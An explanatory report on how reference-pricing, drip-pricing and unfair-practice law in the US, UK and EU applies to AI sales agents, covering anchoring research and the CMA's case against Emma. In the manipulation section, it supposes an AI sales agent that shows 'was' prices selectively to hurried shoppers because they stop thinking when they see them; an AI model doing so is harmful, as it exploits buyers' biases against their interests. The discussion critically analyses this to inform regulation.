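# Reference pricing and drip pricing law as limits on AI sales agents

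## Price claims, consumer law and AI agents that sell

Consumer law limits what a business may tell people about its prices. A shop may not invent a higher "was" price to make today's price look like a bargain, or advertise one figure and add compulsory fees just before payment. The law also limits purchase designs that leave people with things they did not want. Legislators and courts developed these rules for adverts, shop assistants and web pages. In 2026 some businesses also sell through AI sales agents, which are software built on a language model to recommend products, quote prices, bargain or close sales. The business that deploys the agent is the seller, whoever built the software. (Software that searches, bargains or pays on a consumer's behalf is a buyer's agent.) *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority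 (CMA), states that the same rules bind the seller whether a person or an AI agent deals with the customer.

### What the agents do

Walmart's assistant, Sparky, can turn a shopping list, or a child's handwritten note to Santa, into a filled cart, and Walmart is extending it to Mexico and Canada, according to Silberstein (2026) in *Walmart ramps up Sparky features in time for the holidays*. In *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, an opinion piece that argues for stricter duties on such agents, Owens and Law (2026) recount that Walmart's chief executive told investors in April that shoppers who used Sparky spent roughly 35% more than shoppers who did not. This figure is a poor measure of how much the agent persuades anyone, because shoppers chose whether to use it, and somebody stocking up for a party is probably likelier both to open it and to spend more. Smaller shops can get something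 similar from the e-commerce company BigCommerce and its partner Firmly, which are offering merchants agents for their own websites, according to PYMNTS's *BigCommerce and Firmly Hand Every Merchant a Walmart-Style AI Agent* (2026).

The Japanese appliance chain Yamada Denki has gone further towards imitating a salesperson. Its voice agent, which the company avatarin built on an OpenAI speech model, asks follow-up questions about what the shopper needs and adjusts when those needs change. PYMNTS's *AI Voice Agents Take Over the Retail Sales Floor* (2026) reports that about 30,000 people used the agent during a two-week campaign on the chain's online store, and that 92% of survey responses were positive. Those numbers come from OpenAI, which has an interest in favourable results, and they don't include how many people bought anything or what they paid.

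Other agents negotiate prices, such as Nibble, a chatbot that several retailers have added to their sites. The magazine MediaCat reported its launch on the fashion site ASOS. TechRadar's *I tried to bully an AI chatbot* describes how shoppers at Nectar Sleep UK, a mattress brand, can either buy a mattress with a "free" bedding bundle at a set price or press a "Make us an Offer" button and negotiate for the mattress alone.

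A web page is much easier to regulate than an AI sales agent. The seller's lawyers can read the page before it goes up, most visitors see the same words, and an inspector can take a screenshot. An AI sales agent composes its claims when the shopper asks. Yamada Denki's agent retrieves real product data before it answers, which helps, but it words each statement about a price or saving anew, and nobody has approved that wording. Where an agent can bargain, the price is also set during the conversation.

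AI sales agents can also adapt to what shoppers tell them. A shopper who says that their fridge died last night and that they have four people to feed helps the agent choose a fridge, but also reveals something about their reservation price, the highest price they would pay. Consumer advocates worry that sellers will use this information to set prices. *Big Tech's AI Shopping Tools Raise Stakes for 'Surveillance Pricing' Laws* (Swant, 2026) covers the tools that Google announced in January 2026 for selling inside its search engine and its Gemini chatbot, where AI agents can pull live prices from a retailer's systems. Critics feared that these tools would feed personalised prices, which are set for one buyer using data about that buyer. Google replied that the system only keeps prices in chat in line with retailers' own listings, and that its "Direct Offers" feature exists to give discounts.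 Swant notes that Google did not explain how its systems decide who gets an offer, which matters because shoppers who don't get one pay more than those who do.

An AI agent ought to be easier to police than a human salesperson in one respect, because the seller can keep a record of every conversation. Shops never had such a record of what staff told customers on the sales floor.

### Reference prices, drip pricing and dark patterns

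A reference price is a higher price shown beside the asking price so that the asking price looks like a saving. Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *The price isn't right* gives an example from the fashion retailer Oh Polly, which uses Nibble. A shopper found a dress originally priced at £175, on sale for £88, and bargained it down to £76. She saved 14% off the sale price, or 57% off the original price. How good the deal feels depends on which of those earlier prices she has in mind, an effect psychologists call anchoring. One commenter on her video concluded that the original price should never have been that high. The narrower legal issue is whether £175 was a genuine price.

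Drip pricing means showing a partial price first and adding mandatory charges later in the purchase. Between April and December 2025, customers booking lessons with the driving schools AA and BSM saw a headline price that left out a mandatory £3 booking fee. The fee appeared only on the final payment page and could add up to 12% to the price of a single one-hour lesson, according to the law firm Wiggin.

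A dark pattern is a design that steers people into choices they would otherwise be unlikely to make. Dickinson (2025), in *Consumer Rights and Algorithms*, gives the example of a sales offer that the shopper can decline only by clicking a button labelled "No Thanks, I Don't Like Saving Money." The term developed around buttons and screens, but a chatbot can produce similar sentences without a button.

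### The American tests: deception and unfairness

In the United States, the general rule is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. Deception and unfairness are separate grounds with separate tests.

The FTC (1983) drew its test for deception out of decades of cases and set it down in a policy statement for Congress. It finds deception where:

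1. a representation, omission or practice is likely to mislead the consumer,
2. the consumer is acting reasonably in the circumstances, and
3. the representation, omission or practice is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does.

Suppose a mattress seller's agent writes "this was $1,000, it's $750 today", and the seller has never charged $1,000. This would be among the easiest deception cases to prove. The claim is express, so nobody has to argue about what it means. The FTC only has to show that the claim is likely to mislead customers, not that it misled anyone. The FTC also presumes that express claims are material, and it has found cost information material in past cases.

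Now suppose the agent writes "plenty of people pay $1,000 for a bed like this". The agent has said nothing false about this mattress, but a reasonable shopper may well infer a false claim about it. If reasonable consumers could understand a statement in more than one way and one of those meanings is false, the seller is liable for the false one. The FTC can often determine the meaning from the words and their context, but sometimes it needs outside evidence of how consumers understood them, which is slower and more open to dispute.

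The FTC generally leaves alone obvious exaggeration that ordinary buyers don't take seriously, and a seller is not liable for every unusual misreading of its claims. The FTC's statement quotes an older decision that gives the example of the few people who may think all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. If a seller aims a practice at a particular group, such as children or the terminally ill, the FTC judges it from the perspective of a reasonable member of that group.

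The FTC also looks at the whole course of dealing, so a careful qualification in the same message can stop a claim from misleading. But a correction twenty messages later may not be enough, because a seller who uses deception to make the first contact with a buyer may have broken the law even if the buyer learns the truth before paying.

A practice can be unfair under section 5 even if it involves no false statement. Congress added the test for unfairness to section 5 in 1994, and the official text is in govinfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*. The FTC may call a practice unfair only if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh.

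The FTC explained the elements of unfairness in a 1980 policy statement. Its clearest example of coercion is a furnace company whose servicemen took customers' furnaces apart and refused to reassemble them until the customers agreed to buy parts or services. Substantial injury usually means financial loss, and emotional distress alone is not ordinarily enough. A small loss to each of many people can qualify, which matters when one AI agent talks to thousands of shoppers a day. The FTC expects consumers to avoid injury by comparing offers and rejecting bad ones, and it intervenes when a sales technique hinders them from doing so.

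The unfairness standard is therefore hard to apply to an agent that is merely pushy. If a chatbot nags a shopper about a mattress for twenty minutes, the shopper can close the window. The FTC would have to show why, in practice, people didn't or couldn't do so, and then weigh the harm against any benefit to other customers.

### The British and European test: misleading the average consumer

The British rules are in the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, whose chapter on unfair trading came into force on 6 April 2025. The chapter replaced 2008 regulations that had implemented the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, and its basic test remains close to the European one.

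A misleading action is unfair if it meets two conditions. First, the seller must have given false or misleading information about the product, the trader or anything else relevant to the purchase, or presented the offer in a way that is likely to deceive overall, even if every statement in it is correct. The Act also covers other kinds of misleading action, such as causing confusion with a rival's brand. Second, the practice must be likely to cause the average consumer to take a transactional decision that they would not have taken otherwise.

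The average consumer is reasonably well informed, reasonably observant and reasonably circumspect; the EU directive, as Dickinson quotes it, uses nearly the same words. This is a legal standard, not a statistical average. If a seller directs a practice at a particular group, the test uses an average member of that group. The same applies to people whom the seller could reasonably foresee would be particularly vulnerable to the practice because of their age, health, credulity or circumstances. An advert's audience can be described in advance, but an AI sales agent talks to one buyer at a time, and an agent that has just read that the buyer's fridge has broken has fairly good notice of that buyer's circumstances. The wording doesn't make clear how far a court would narrow "group" towards a single buyer.

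A transactional decision is any decision about whether, how or on what terms to buy, keep or dispose of a product, or exercise contractual rights over it. The definition covers smaller steps toward a purchase, such as clicking through to a product. So a false "was" price that draws a shopper into a conversation can matter even if the shopper buys nothing.

The same effect test applies to misleading omissions and aggressive practices. Giving information late or unclearly can count as an omission. Aggressive practices include undue influence, which means exploiting a position of power over a consumer to apply pressure in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision. Unlike American unfairness law, the definition has no step for weighing the practice's benefits.

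For some conduct, the Act drops the effect test, so an enforcer has to prove what the seller did but not what an average consumer would have done in response. A seller who invites a consumer to buy at a price must give the total price, including every charge the buyer will necessarily incur, and leaving it out is unfair in itself. A schedule to the Act also lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, 32 of them by Bromley Council's count in its guidance for traders.

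The CMA can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, and it has started to use this power. In April 2026 it fined the company behind AA and BSM £7 million, reduced to £4.2 million on settlement. Wiggin reports that in June the CMA fined Marks Electrical £720,000 after settlement for adding paid services to customers' baskets without their express consent, and StubHub UK £889,200 for leaving mandatory fees out of its ticket listings. In the United States, Section 5 instead ties civil penalties to knowing breaches of an FTC rule, breaches of a final order, and conduct that the seller knows the FTC has already found unlawful in such an order.

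### Records and judgements

The CMA's early cases concerned practices that software can find, and apparently did find, by going through a checkout. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *CMA issues first fines under its new UK direct consumer enforcement powers* (2026) traces the investigations to the regulator's use of AI agents to monitor purchases at scale. A fee added late in a sale shows up in a transcript just as it does on a payment page, and the seller's sales records can show whether anyone ever paid $1,000 for the mattress. Neither transcripts nor sales records can establish, without further argument, whether a remark about the broken fridge pressured the buyer enough to significantly limit their ability to make an informed decision.

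An AI sales agent has to follow all of these rules at once, in sentences that no one at the company has read beforehand. Which rules can a seller or regulator check using the agent's records and conversations, and which require judging how the agent affects people?

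## Anchoring and the line between informing and exploiting

Consumer law mostly regulates whether a "was" price is true, rather than how it influences a buyer's judgement. Whether that is sensible depends on how seeing a number first changes what people will pay, and on how much of that change comes from what they think the number means.

### How anchoring works

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) reports the best-known demonstration of anchoring. Subjects watched a wheel of fortune produce a number between 0 and 100, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got a 10 and 45 in the group that got a 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not shrink the gap.

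The anchoring index, a rough measure of the effect's strength, is the gap between the estimates divided by the gap between the anchors. It is 0% if people ignore the anchor and 100% if their estimates move one for one with it. For the wheel experiment it is 36%, since anchors 55 points apart produced estimates 20 points apart.

Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number in front of them and adjust, but stop too early. They found the same effect when people supplied their own starting point. Two groups of high school students had five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8, which is 40,320. The median estimate was 2,250 in the group that saw 8×7×6×5×4×3×2×1 and 512 in the group that saw the numbers in ascending order. Presumably each group multiplied the first few numbers and guessed upwards from there.

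An anchor doesn't have to be plausible to work. Plous's textbook chapter *Anchoring and Adjustment* describes an experiment in which Quattrone and colleagues asked people whether the average college textbook cost more or less than $7,128.53, then asked for an estimate. Absurd figures like this worked just as well as sensible ones. But Plous points out that most anchoring studies ask about things people neither know nor care much about, whereas somebody buying a mattress has other prices to look at and their own money at stake.

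### Anchors on prices

The standard test of anchoring on informed people is Northcraft and Neale's study of house prices, from 1987. They ran it on students as well as estate agents, and Plous gives the results for the agents. Dozens of them spent twenty minutes touring one of two houses in Tucson, Arizona, with a ten-page packet of the information that agents normally use to value a home. Everyone who saw a given house got the same packet except for its list price, which ranged from 11–12% below the official appraisal to 11–12% above it. These are the agents' average answers for the house with an appraisal of $135,000:

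| List price in the packet | Agents' estimate of the appraised value | Lowest offer they would accept as seller |
|---|---|---|
| $119,900 | $114,204 | $111,136 |
| $129,900 | $126,772 | $122,254 |
| $139,900 | $125,041 | $121,884 |
| $149,900 | $128,754 | $123,818 |

Between the top and bottom rows, a $30,000 difference in list price moved the agents' valuations by about $14,500, an anchoring index of 49%. Only one agent in ten named the list price among their top three considerations.

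The table only weakly supports the claim this study is usually cited for, that an inflated price fools even experts. Nearly all of the difference in valuations came from the lowest list price. Raising the list price by $20,000, from $129,900 to $149,900, increased valuations by only about $2,000. Results for the other house were similar overall, but a sample of a few dozen agents is too small to establish how much an overstated price affects valuations compared with an understated one.

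A later experiment, *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, found an index of 67% for estate agents. (Language models can show anchoring too, so using a buyer's agent is not a sure defence.)

The evidence for anchoring is weaker when the number is less relevant. Crompton and Jeong (2019), in *Experiments Testing the Effectiveness of Purposeful Anchoring on Reference Price*, ran three experiments on students to test whether managers of public leisure services could use anchors to make higher fees acceptable. Relevant numbers shifted the students' idea of a fair price in some conditions but not in others. Numbers unrelated to the service had no effect, whereas the unrelated number in the wheel of fortune experiment did. This may be because people have some idea of what a swim costs but very little idea of how many UN members are African.

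A "was" price is highly relevant, though, and the findings on its effects are more consistent. *Strengthening the Influence of Advertised Reference Prices* (2013) summarizes research in which such prices raise people's estimates of the normal price, a fair price and their own savings, as well as their intention to buy and, in one study, actual sales. Exaggerating the reference price doesn't reliably remove the effect. In *Consumer evaluation of reference price advertisements*, a pair of experiments, the level of even a highly implausible reference price affected how good a deal people thought they were getting. Showing them other prices as well made no difference in that case.

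Urbany, Bearden and Weilbaker, who ran an influential experiment on exaggerated reference prices in 1988, suggested that consumers may believe such prices because they think exaggerating is illegal and that "the law is strictly enforced" (quoted in Armstrong and Chen, *Discount Pricing*, 2017). Research for the Advertising Standards Authority, which the High Court described in passing in *Competition and Markets Authority v Emma Matratzen GmbH & Ors* (2026), suggests that British shoppers think similarly. If so, an unenforced rule against false discounts may be worse for buyers than no rule, because it gives them a reason to trust claims they ought to doubt.

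### The argument behind the truth test

No statute spells out why the law looks at the truth of a price comparison and ignores its pull. The rules make most sense if something like this argument lies behind them:

1. A true comparison gives the buyer evidence of what the product is worth.
2. A false comparison leads the buyer to the same conclusion without the evidence.
3. Every price anchors, so nobody could ban anchoring without banning prices.
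4. Regulators should therefore police whether the anchor is true and leave anchoring itself alone.

Armstrong and Chen show that a past price can be evidence of value, even for a perfectly rational buyer. Suppose some early customers know a lot about mattresses and later ones know very little. The experts would refuse to pay £1,000 for a bad mattress, so a later customer who learns that the seller charged £1,000 has learned something about its quality. The inference works only because people who could judge the mattress had the chance to turn it down. If the seller asked £1,000 and hardly anyone paid it, the later customer has learned only what the seller hoped to get. The first premise is therefore well supported for prices that people paid but doubtful for prices that a seller merely asked.

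The second premise is harder to assess because a "was" price might influence buyers in either of two ways. It might work as a claim, in which case what matters is whether buyers believe it and whether it's true. Or it might work like the number on the wheel of fortune, which influenced people even though nobody thought it meant anything. In that case, a true "was" price and a false one would affect buyers in much the same way, and checking whether the price is true would do little to address that effect.

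The best evidence on this comes from an experiment with 900 participants, whose choices affected their earnings. *The Power of Revealing True Prices* (Staelin, Urbany and Ngwe, 2023) found that putting a high regular price beside the sale price made people significantly more likely to buy, but that this effect disappeared when the label also gave the price the shop had charged most often in recent months. This seems to support the truth test, because a number that worked like the wheel of fortune should have kept some of its effect after the correction. It isn't conclusive, because the correction was itself a low number and may have acted as a rival anchor. Plous suggests a similar remedy for anchoring in general, thinking of a figure that is equally extreme in the opposite direction.

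The third premise, that anchoring is unavoidable, is true. An ordinary list price anchored the estate agents, and an agent that opens a negotiation at any figure will anchor the customer to some extent. But the conclusion claims more than the premise supports. A regulator can't forbid all anchoring, but it could still examine why a seller chose a particular anchor, when it appeared and who saw it, even if the anchor was a true statement.

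### True anchors that cause trouble

An AI agent selling a £750 mattress might truthfully mention that the same shop sells a handmade one for £4,000. This gives the shopper almost no information about what the £750 mattress is worth. British and EU law can apply if the overall presentation is likely to deceive, for instance by suggesting that the two mattresses are similar. A shopper who understands that they aren't has no false belief, though the higher price may still raise what they are willing to pay. Crompton and Jeong's results suggest that this effect may be small when the comparison is clearly irrelevant, so allowing such comparisons probably does buyers little harm.

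A more serious problem arises when a seller charges a price mainly to discount it later. For example, a seller offers a mattress at £1,000 for a few months, expects almost nobody to buy it, and then advertises "was £1,000, now £500". Every word is accurate, but the first premise lacks evidence because few people ever judged the mattress to be worth £1,000. The High Court's figures for Emma, an online mattress seller, include mattresses that were at full price for more than half of a period but made fewer than 5% of their sales at that price. The truth test can still work here if "was £1,000" also implies that £1,000 was a real selling price, but that leaves the question of what makes a price real.

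Timing can mislead in a similar way. A University of Florida (2022) release describes a study of Amazon listings by Jinhong Xie and two colleagues, who looked at sellers that raised a product's price and began displaying a higher list price at the same time. Shoppers saw what looked like a discount but paid more than they would have before it appeared. Sales still rose, and the products climbed Amazon's rankings. The list price might be accurate in such a case, but the suggestion that today is a good day to buy is false. An AI sales agent could mislead customers this way without anyone intending it, if it correctly reports the current price and the list price from the seller's catalogue and announces a saving.

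The truth test is least effective against a true anchor that a seller chose because of who the buyer is. People differ in how they respond to reference prices. *Reference prices in retail advertisements*, for example, found that the response depends on a shopper's "need for cognition", roughly how much they enjoy thinking things through. Suppose an agent has learned from thousands of sales that shoppers who write short, hurried messages respond strongly to "was" prices, while those who ask about spring counts want specifications. It gives hurried shoppers the genuine £1,000 "was" price and gives the others an accurate table of materials.

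One defence of the agent is that good salespeople have always emphasised whatever interests the customer, and a genuine past price is useful to somebody with no time to do research. The objection is that the agent chose to show the price because this kind of buyer tends to stop thinking once they see it, and would have done so even if the comparison had been worthless to them.

### Manipulation without a false statement

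That objection is central to theories of manipulation. On these accounts, an influence is manipulative when it bypasses or subverts a person's deliberation, which a true statement can do as well as a false one. In a footnote in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, Hinrichs and De Hert (2025) sketch the idea's history in legal scholarship. Hanson and Kysar argued in 1999 that market manipulation was an inevitable market failure, and Calo explored in 2013 how technology would help businesses exploit the ways consumers depart from rational choice. Recent EU rules on dark patterns similarly refer to techniques that "subvert or impair" people's autonomy.

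A manipulation standard would cover an AI agent that sorts customers by how easily a "was" price sways them. If applied consistently, it would also cover much ordinary selling, such as background music and prices ending in 99p, because these don't appeal to customers' reason either.

A standard limited to hidden influence fits anchoring badly. Tversky and Kahneman's subjects watched the wheel spin and the estate agents had the list price in their packets, so both groups could see the number. Yet most of the agents gave no sign of knowing how much it had affected them. Whether that influence counts as hidden depends on whether the seller has to conceal the number or only its effect. A seller who conceals nothing can reasonably say that it has no way to reveal an effect the buyer doesn't notice.

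An inspector would also struggle to show that a buyer's deliberation failed, because that requires knowing how the buyer decided. A narrower rule looks more workable for AI sales agents. It would keep the truth test and ban choosing price comparisons according to a buyer's apparent susceptibility. An inspector could check for this by running the same purchase repeatedly, changing only how the buyer comes across, and seeing when the "was" price appears. The rule would miss a seller that uses the same manipulative line on everyone, but it would cover tailoring comparisons to individual buyers, which software does much better than a printed price tag.

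### What the EU Court of Justice decided about bias

In November 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on how far existing law takes account of weaknesses in people's reasoning. Compass Banca, an Italian lender, had asked customers to sign for a personal loan and an insurance policy at the same time, although the policy covered risks unrelated to the loan. Customers could refuse the insurance, but Italy's competition authority found that they widely saw the two as a single, inseparable offer, an effect it described as a framing bias. The authority asked for a seven-day gap between the two signatures. The bank offered other changes instead, and the authority rejected them, classed the practice as aggressive and fined the bank €4.7 million.

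When the bank appealed, the Italian Council of State asked the EU court whether the law should still treat the average consumer as the perfectly rational *homo economicus* of economic theory, given research on bounded rationality. The court used neither term. According to Hinrichs and De Hert, it answered that the legal standard had never assumed a perfectly rational consumer. The word "reasonably" in the legal definition leaves room for cognitive biases, and national courts may consider them when judging how a typical buyer would react.

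The court then held that a risk of bias doesn't by itself make a practice unfair. There must be proof that, in the particular circumstances, the practice affects a reasonably careful person "to such an extent as to materially distort his or her behaviour". The commentary *Who is the average consumer?* (2024), which quotes this passage, interprets it as a high standard. So do Hinrichs and De Hert, who also expect courts in different countries to disagree about when it has been met, because the judgment gives little guidance on what evidence would be enough.

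On whether the bank had been aggressive, the court held that presenting the two contracts together does not in itself involve pressure, even if it is likely to create a bias. Without pressure there is no undue influence. The practice could still be misleading if it gave customers the false impression that they couldn't get the loan without the insurance. On that question, the court pointed out that loan applicants usually need the money, the contracts were complex, both offers arrived together and there was little time to decide. It left the final assessment to the Italian courts. If they found the practice unfair, the authority could order this bank to allow a cooling-off period, provided that no less intrusive measure would work equally well. It could not impose such a period on traders as a general precaution.

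The truth test therefore largely survives in EU law. A seller who uses a biasing presentation faces the most legal risk when the bias leaves the buyer believing something false. If the agent shows a hurried shopper a genuine past price and applies no pressure, an enforcer would probably have to rely on the directive's general ban on unfair practices and prove a material distortion of behaviour. That would be very hard to prove against most sellers, but it might be easier against a business that has tested which comparisons work on which customers, since its test results would show how much behaviour changed. British courts can take the judgment into account but are not bound by it, because it came after Brexit.

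### Do buyers gain from a ban on false discounts?

Economists disagree about whether policing false "was" prices helps consumers. For half a century, the FTC has in effect treated it as not worth the trouble. Staelin and colleagues trace this to the assumptions that shoppers look at the selling price and ignore inflated reference prices, and that competition punishes sellers who cheat. Politics also played a part. In 1969, critics accused the agency of wasting its resources on "trivial pursuits" (Friedman 2016, *Reconsidering Fictitious Pricing*).

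Armstrong and Chen give a more careful reason for doubt. In their model, one seller charges a first price *p* to early customers and then sells to a separate group of later customers, who can't see what the first price was. The seller's total profit is

π₁(*p*) + π₂(*p*, *b*)

where *b* is the first price that the later customers believe in. A higher *b* makes them keener to buy, because they infer better quality or simply enjoy a bargain. Under an honesty rule, *b* has to equal *p*. Without a rule, trusting buyers believe whatever the seller claims, while sceptical buyers ignore the claim and work out what the seller would really have charged.

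To illustrate the results, suppose that production costs nothing, the seller sells 10 − *p* units to early customers, its later profit is 2*b*, and trusting buyers will believe any claim up to 9.

| Situation | First price charged | First price later buyers believe | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule, trusting buyers | 5 | 9 | 43 |
| Honesty rule | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| No rule, sceptical buyers | 5 | 5 | 35 |

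The order of the profits is a general result of the model. A seller with sceptical customers wants an honesty rule, because they won't believe its genuine discounts without one. If a seller objects to the rule, it must think its customers are trusting.

The example also provides an argument against a ban. Under the honesty rule, the seller raises its first price from 5 to 6 because a high first price is now the only way to impress later customers, so early customers pay more. In the version where the seller chooses its product's quality, the rule leads it to raise quality too, and welfare improves. But welfare falls in the version where a shop is clearing unsold stock, because the first price rises while quality stays fixed.

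Staelin and colleagues reach a much firmer conclusion, that false reference prices substantially harm consumers. They counter the FTC's first assumption with evidence that reference prices make people willing to pay more. They counter the second with economic models in which tougher competition encourages sellers to publish "noisy" information, because confused customers are less likely to leave for a cheaper rival. They also cite three recent empirical cases in which sellers used reference prices that customers rarely or never paid. In these cases, the prices changed what people chose, and the sellers earned more.

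The two papers conflict less than their conclusions imply. Much of the difference depends on whether buyers are trusting or sceptical, and the experiments suggest they are trusting, at least for now. That makes the case for enforcement fairly strong. But Armstrong and Chen's warning about higher first prices applies even when later buyers are completely naive. The 900-person experiment couldn't have detected that problem because it tested how shoppers react, not how sellers set prices.

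Staelin and colleagues propose a compulsory disclosure rather than a ban. The same disclosure cancelled the effect in their experiment. In their example, a shop labels a sofa with a regular price of $1,399 and a sale price of $599, having offered it at $1,399 for two of the past twelve weeks and at $599 for the other ten. The label would have to add "True Normal Price $599". An AI sales agent could include this figure whenever it mentioned a discount, and software could check that it had done so. But the figure depends on how long the shop offered each price, not on how many sofas it sold. A shop that asked $1,399 for seven weeks without selling any, and $599 for the other five, could truthfully give its normal price as $1,399.

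## When a "was" price is genuine

Under American and British law, a shop that asks $1,399 for a sofa for seven weeks and sells none can still advertise a saving against that price if the price was genuine. The general rules set no minimum number of days or sales, so regulators and courts have had to work out what counts as evidence. They look at how long the seller asked the price, how many people paid it, and what the seller expected when setting it. The difficult cases involve prices that sellers asked for a long time but hardly anyone paid.

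### The American guides

The FTC's 1964 *Guides Against Deceptive Pricing* explain how the agency applies section 5's ban on deception to discounts. A seller may advertise a reduction from its own former price if that was the "actual, bona fide price" at which it regularly offered the product to the public for a reasonably substantial period.

Under the guides, a "was" price can be genuine even if nobody bought the product at that price. But a seller who made no sales at that price has to be especially careful. It must have offered the product at the higher price openly and actively, in the recent and regular course of its business, honestly and in good faith, and not in order to set up a later comparison.

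The guides illustrate this with a shop that normally sells a pen for $7.50. The shop raises the price to $10 for a few days, knowing it will sell few or none, then returns to $7.50 and advertises the pens as a bargain that used to cost $10. The FTC regards that claim as false, even though the shop did ask $10, because the higher price was brief, the shop didn't expect people to pay it, and its purpose was to make the usual price look like a reduction.

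The guides also distinguish between asking prices and selling prices. A seller should not write "formerly sold at $10" unless it made substantial sales at $10. This rule is easy to follow on a printed sign, but an AI sales agent constantly rewords price claims. If the catalogue lists an item as "was $1,000", the agent might tell a shopper that people were paying $1,000 last month. That sounds interchangeable with the catalogue's wording in conversation, but it needs sales at that price to back it up.

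The best-known argument for the FTC's reluctance to police false former prices comes from *Beyond Nader*, a 1977 Harvard Law Review article by Robert Pitofsky, a law professor who later chaired the agency. He argued that discount claims help price competition because they let cheaper shops tell people they are cheaper, and that honest discounters may stop making them if the FTC prosecutes such claims aggressively. This is a good argument for letting a discounter compare its prices with a department store's, but it is much weaker when a shop invents its own former price, which gives buyers no information about where else they could shop.

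Private lawsuits under state law have filled some of the gap. In *Hinojos v. Kohl's*, a customer of the department store chain Kohl's alleged that its "original" prices were false and that he wouldn't have bought the goods without the apparent discounts. The trial court dismissed his claim, reasoning that he had lost no money because he received the goods at the advertised price. In 2013 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, reversed that decision. It held that a buyer who spends money because of a false former price has lost money, even if there is nothing wrong with the goods. The court decided only whether he could sue, not whether Kohl's prices were false. Its ruling interpreted California statutes, so buyers in other states depend on their own states' laws.

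### Honest belief in the Officers Club case

In 2005 Britain's Office of Fair Trading (OFT), a predecessor of the CMA, took the clothing chain The Officers Club to court over its "70% off" advertising. The OFT argued that the chain had never expected to sell a significant proportion of its clothes at the higher prices and had set them only so it could advertise a discount later.

As the High Court recounted in its 2026 judgment on Emma, the judge in the earlier case, Etherton, held that the adverts implied more than that the price used to be higher. Customers would also understand that the higher price was genuine rather than artificial, and that the chain had offered a substantial proportion of the goods at that price for a reasonably substantial time. For the price to be genuine, he held, the chain had to honestly believe it was appropriate for the goods.

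Etherton did not object to planned discounts, provided the chain honestly believed it could sell significant numbers of a jacket at the higher price and offered significant numbers at that price. He saw no reason why a reasonable customer would then feel cheated merely because the chain had always meant to cut the price later to sell more jackets faster.

He didn't decide whether the seller's belief also had to be reasonable, because the OFT hadn't argued that it did. But he noted that if a belief is unreasonable, the seller may not really have held it. For example, if the jacket cost far more than anything comparable in other shops, a court might doubt that the chain ever expected to sell it at that price.

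### The case against Emma

The CMA opened an investigation into Emma, a German mattress maker, in November 2022 and sued it in October 2024. The court applied the 2008 regulations rather than the 2024 Act, but the basic test for a misleading claim is much the same under both.

Part of the case ended in May 2026, when Emma admitted using misleading countdown timers and false "high demand" messages (CMA, 2026). The rest concerned its "was" prices. Emma had already accepted that it should not use a reference price unless it had offered the mattress at that price for at least as long as it offered the discount. The CMA also wanted a fixed volume requirement, which would require Emma to make a set share of its sales at the reference price.

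The CMA asked for one sale at the reference price for every two at the discounted price. To sell 200 mattresses as "was £1,000, now £750", Emma would need to sell 100 at £1,000. The rule would also cover introductory offers, where the full-price sales come after the discounted ones.

The CMA accepted that a ratio alone would be too rigid and proposed what the court called "safety valves". Clearance sales of remaining stock would get special treatment, and a 15% margin of error would protect Emma if a promotion was more popular than Emma expected.

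Simba, another online mattress seller, had already accepted the ratio in a settlement, and the CMA wanted the rest of the sector to follow the same rule so that Simba wouldn't be at a disadvantage. It therefore put the ratio in its guidance for mattress sellers, *Discount and reference pricing principles* (2024), and added that it would take the same principles into account when enforcing the law in other sectors.

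The CMA's strongest evidence was Emma's sales data. The table shows the share of time Emma offered four mattresses at full price and the share of units it sold at that price.

| Mattress | Time at full price, Dec 2022–Aug 2023 | Units sold at full price | Time at full price, Sept 2023–Feb 2024 | Units sold at full price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emma Original | 48.91% | 3.98% | 56.04% | 4.90% |
| Emma Premium | 58.76% | 1.46% | 67.21% | 0.02% |
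| Emma Next Gen Premium | 54.10% | 0.37% | 50.55% | 0.99% |
| Emma Hybrid | 69.34% | 3.64% | 93.31% | 3.73% |

If the Emma Original had sold at a steady rate in the earlier period, about 49% of its sales would have been at full price. Only 4% were, so it sold roughly 23 times as fast when Emma discounted it. The gap was even larger for the Hybrid. In the later period, Emma discounted it only about 7% of the time, but 96% of its sales were at a discount. Part of the gap may be seasonal, because mattress demand peaks around Black Friday, Boxing Day and the January sales.

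The CMA argued from figures like these that a "was" price implies a good deal compared with the usual price. If nearly everyone pays £750, then £750 is the usual price, and a shopper who pays it isn't getting a deal. Emma agreed that a reference price had to be "genuine", but it rejected the word "usual". It accepted that very low sales at a price might suggest the price wasn't genuine, but denied that sales figures alone could decide the question.

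The CMA also argued that Emma set out to deceive people. In internal guidelines from around 2022, Emma told staff to "go for high-price high-discount all the time" in countries with no legal risk, which apparently included the UK. In March 2022, the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which polices British adverts, ruled against two of Emma's promotions. A member of the UK team then emailed colleagues about less direct ways to continue the strategy, and promised to keep finding "the most aggressive solutions".

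The judge, Mr Justice Richards, thought these documents could show a company trying to deceive customers, but could also show one trying to discount as much as the law allowed. Dennis Schmoltzi, one of Emma's founders, said in a witness statement that Emma set its full prices towards the top of an affordable range and gave bigger discounts during sales, instead of charging a low price all year. The judge found this explanation plausible and accepted it, because the CMA had not cross-examined Schmoltzi.

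### Two mattresses at £750

The judge tested the CMA's argument on two imaginary mattresses. Emma offers each at £1,000 before advertising it as "£1,000 £750".

In one example, Emma offers the mattress at £1,000 for three months, genuinely believing the price is realistic and not knowing that a competitor sells a comparable one for £800. Emma sells none. It then discovers the competitor, cuts the price to £750, and sells 100 mattresses on the first day. The judge did not accept that the "was" price misled all 100 buyers, as a 1:2 ratio would imply because nobody had paid £1,000. Many of these buyers would have compared prices and declined to pay £1,000, and they could reasonably feel they were right to wait.

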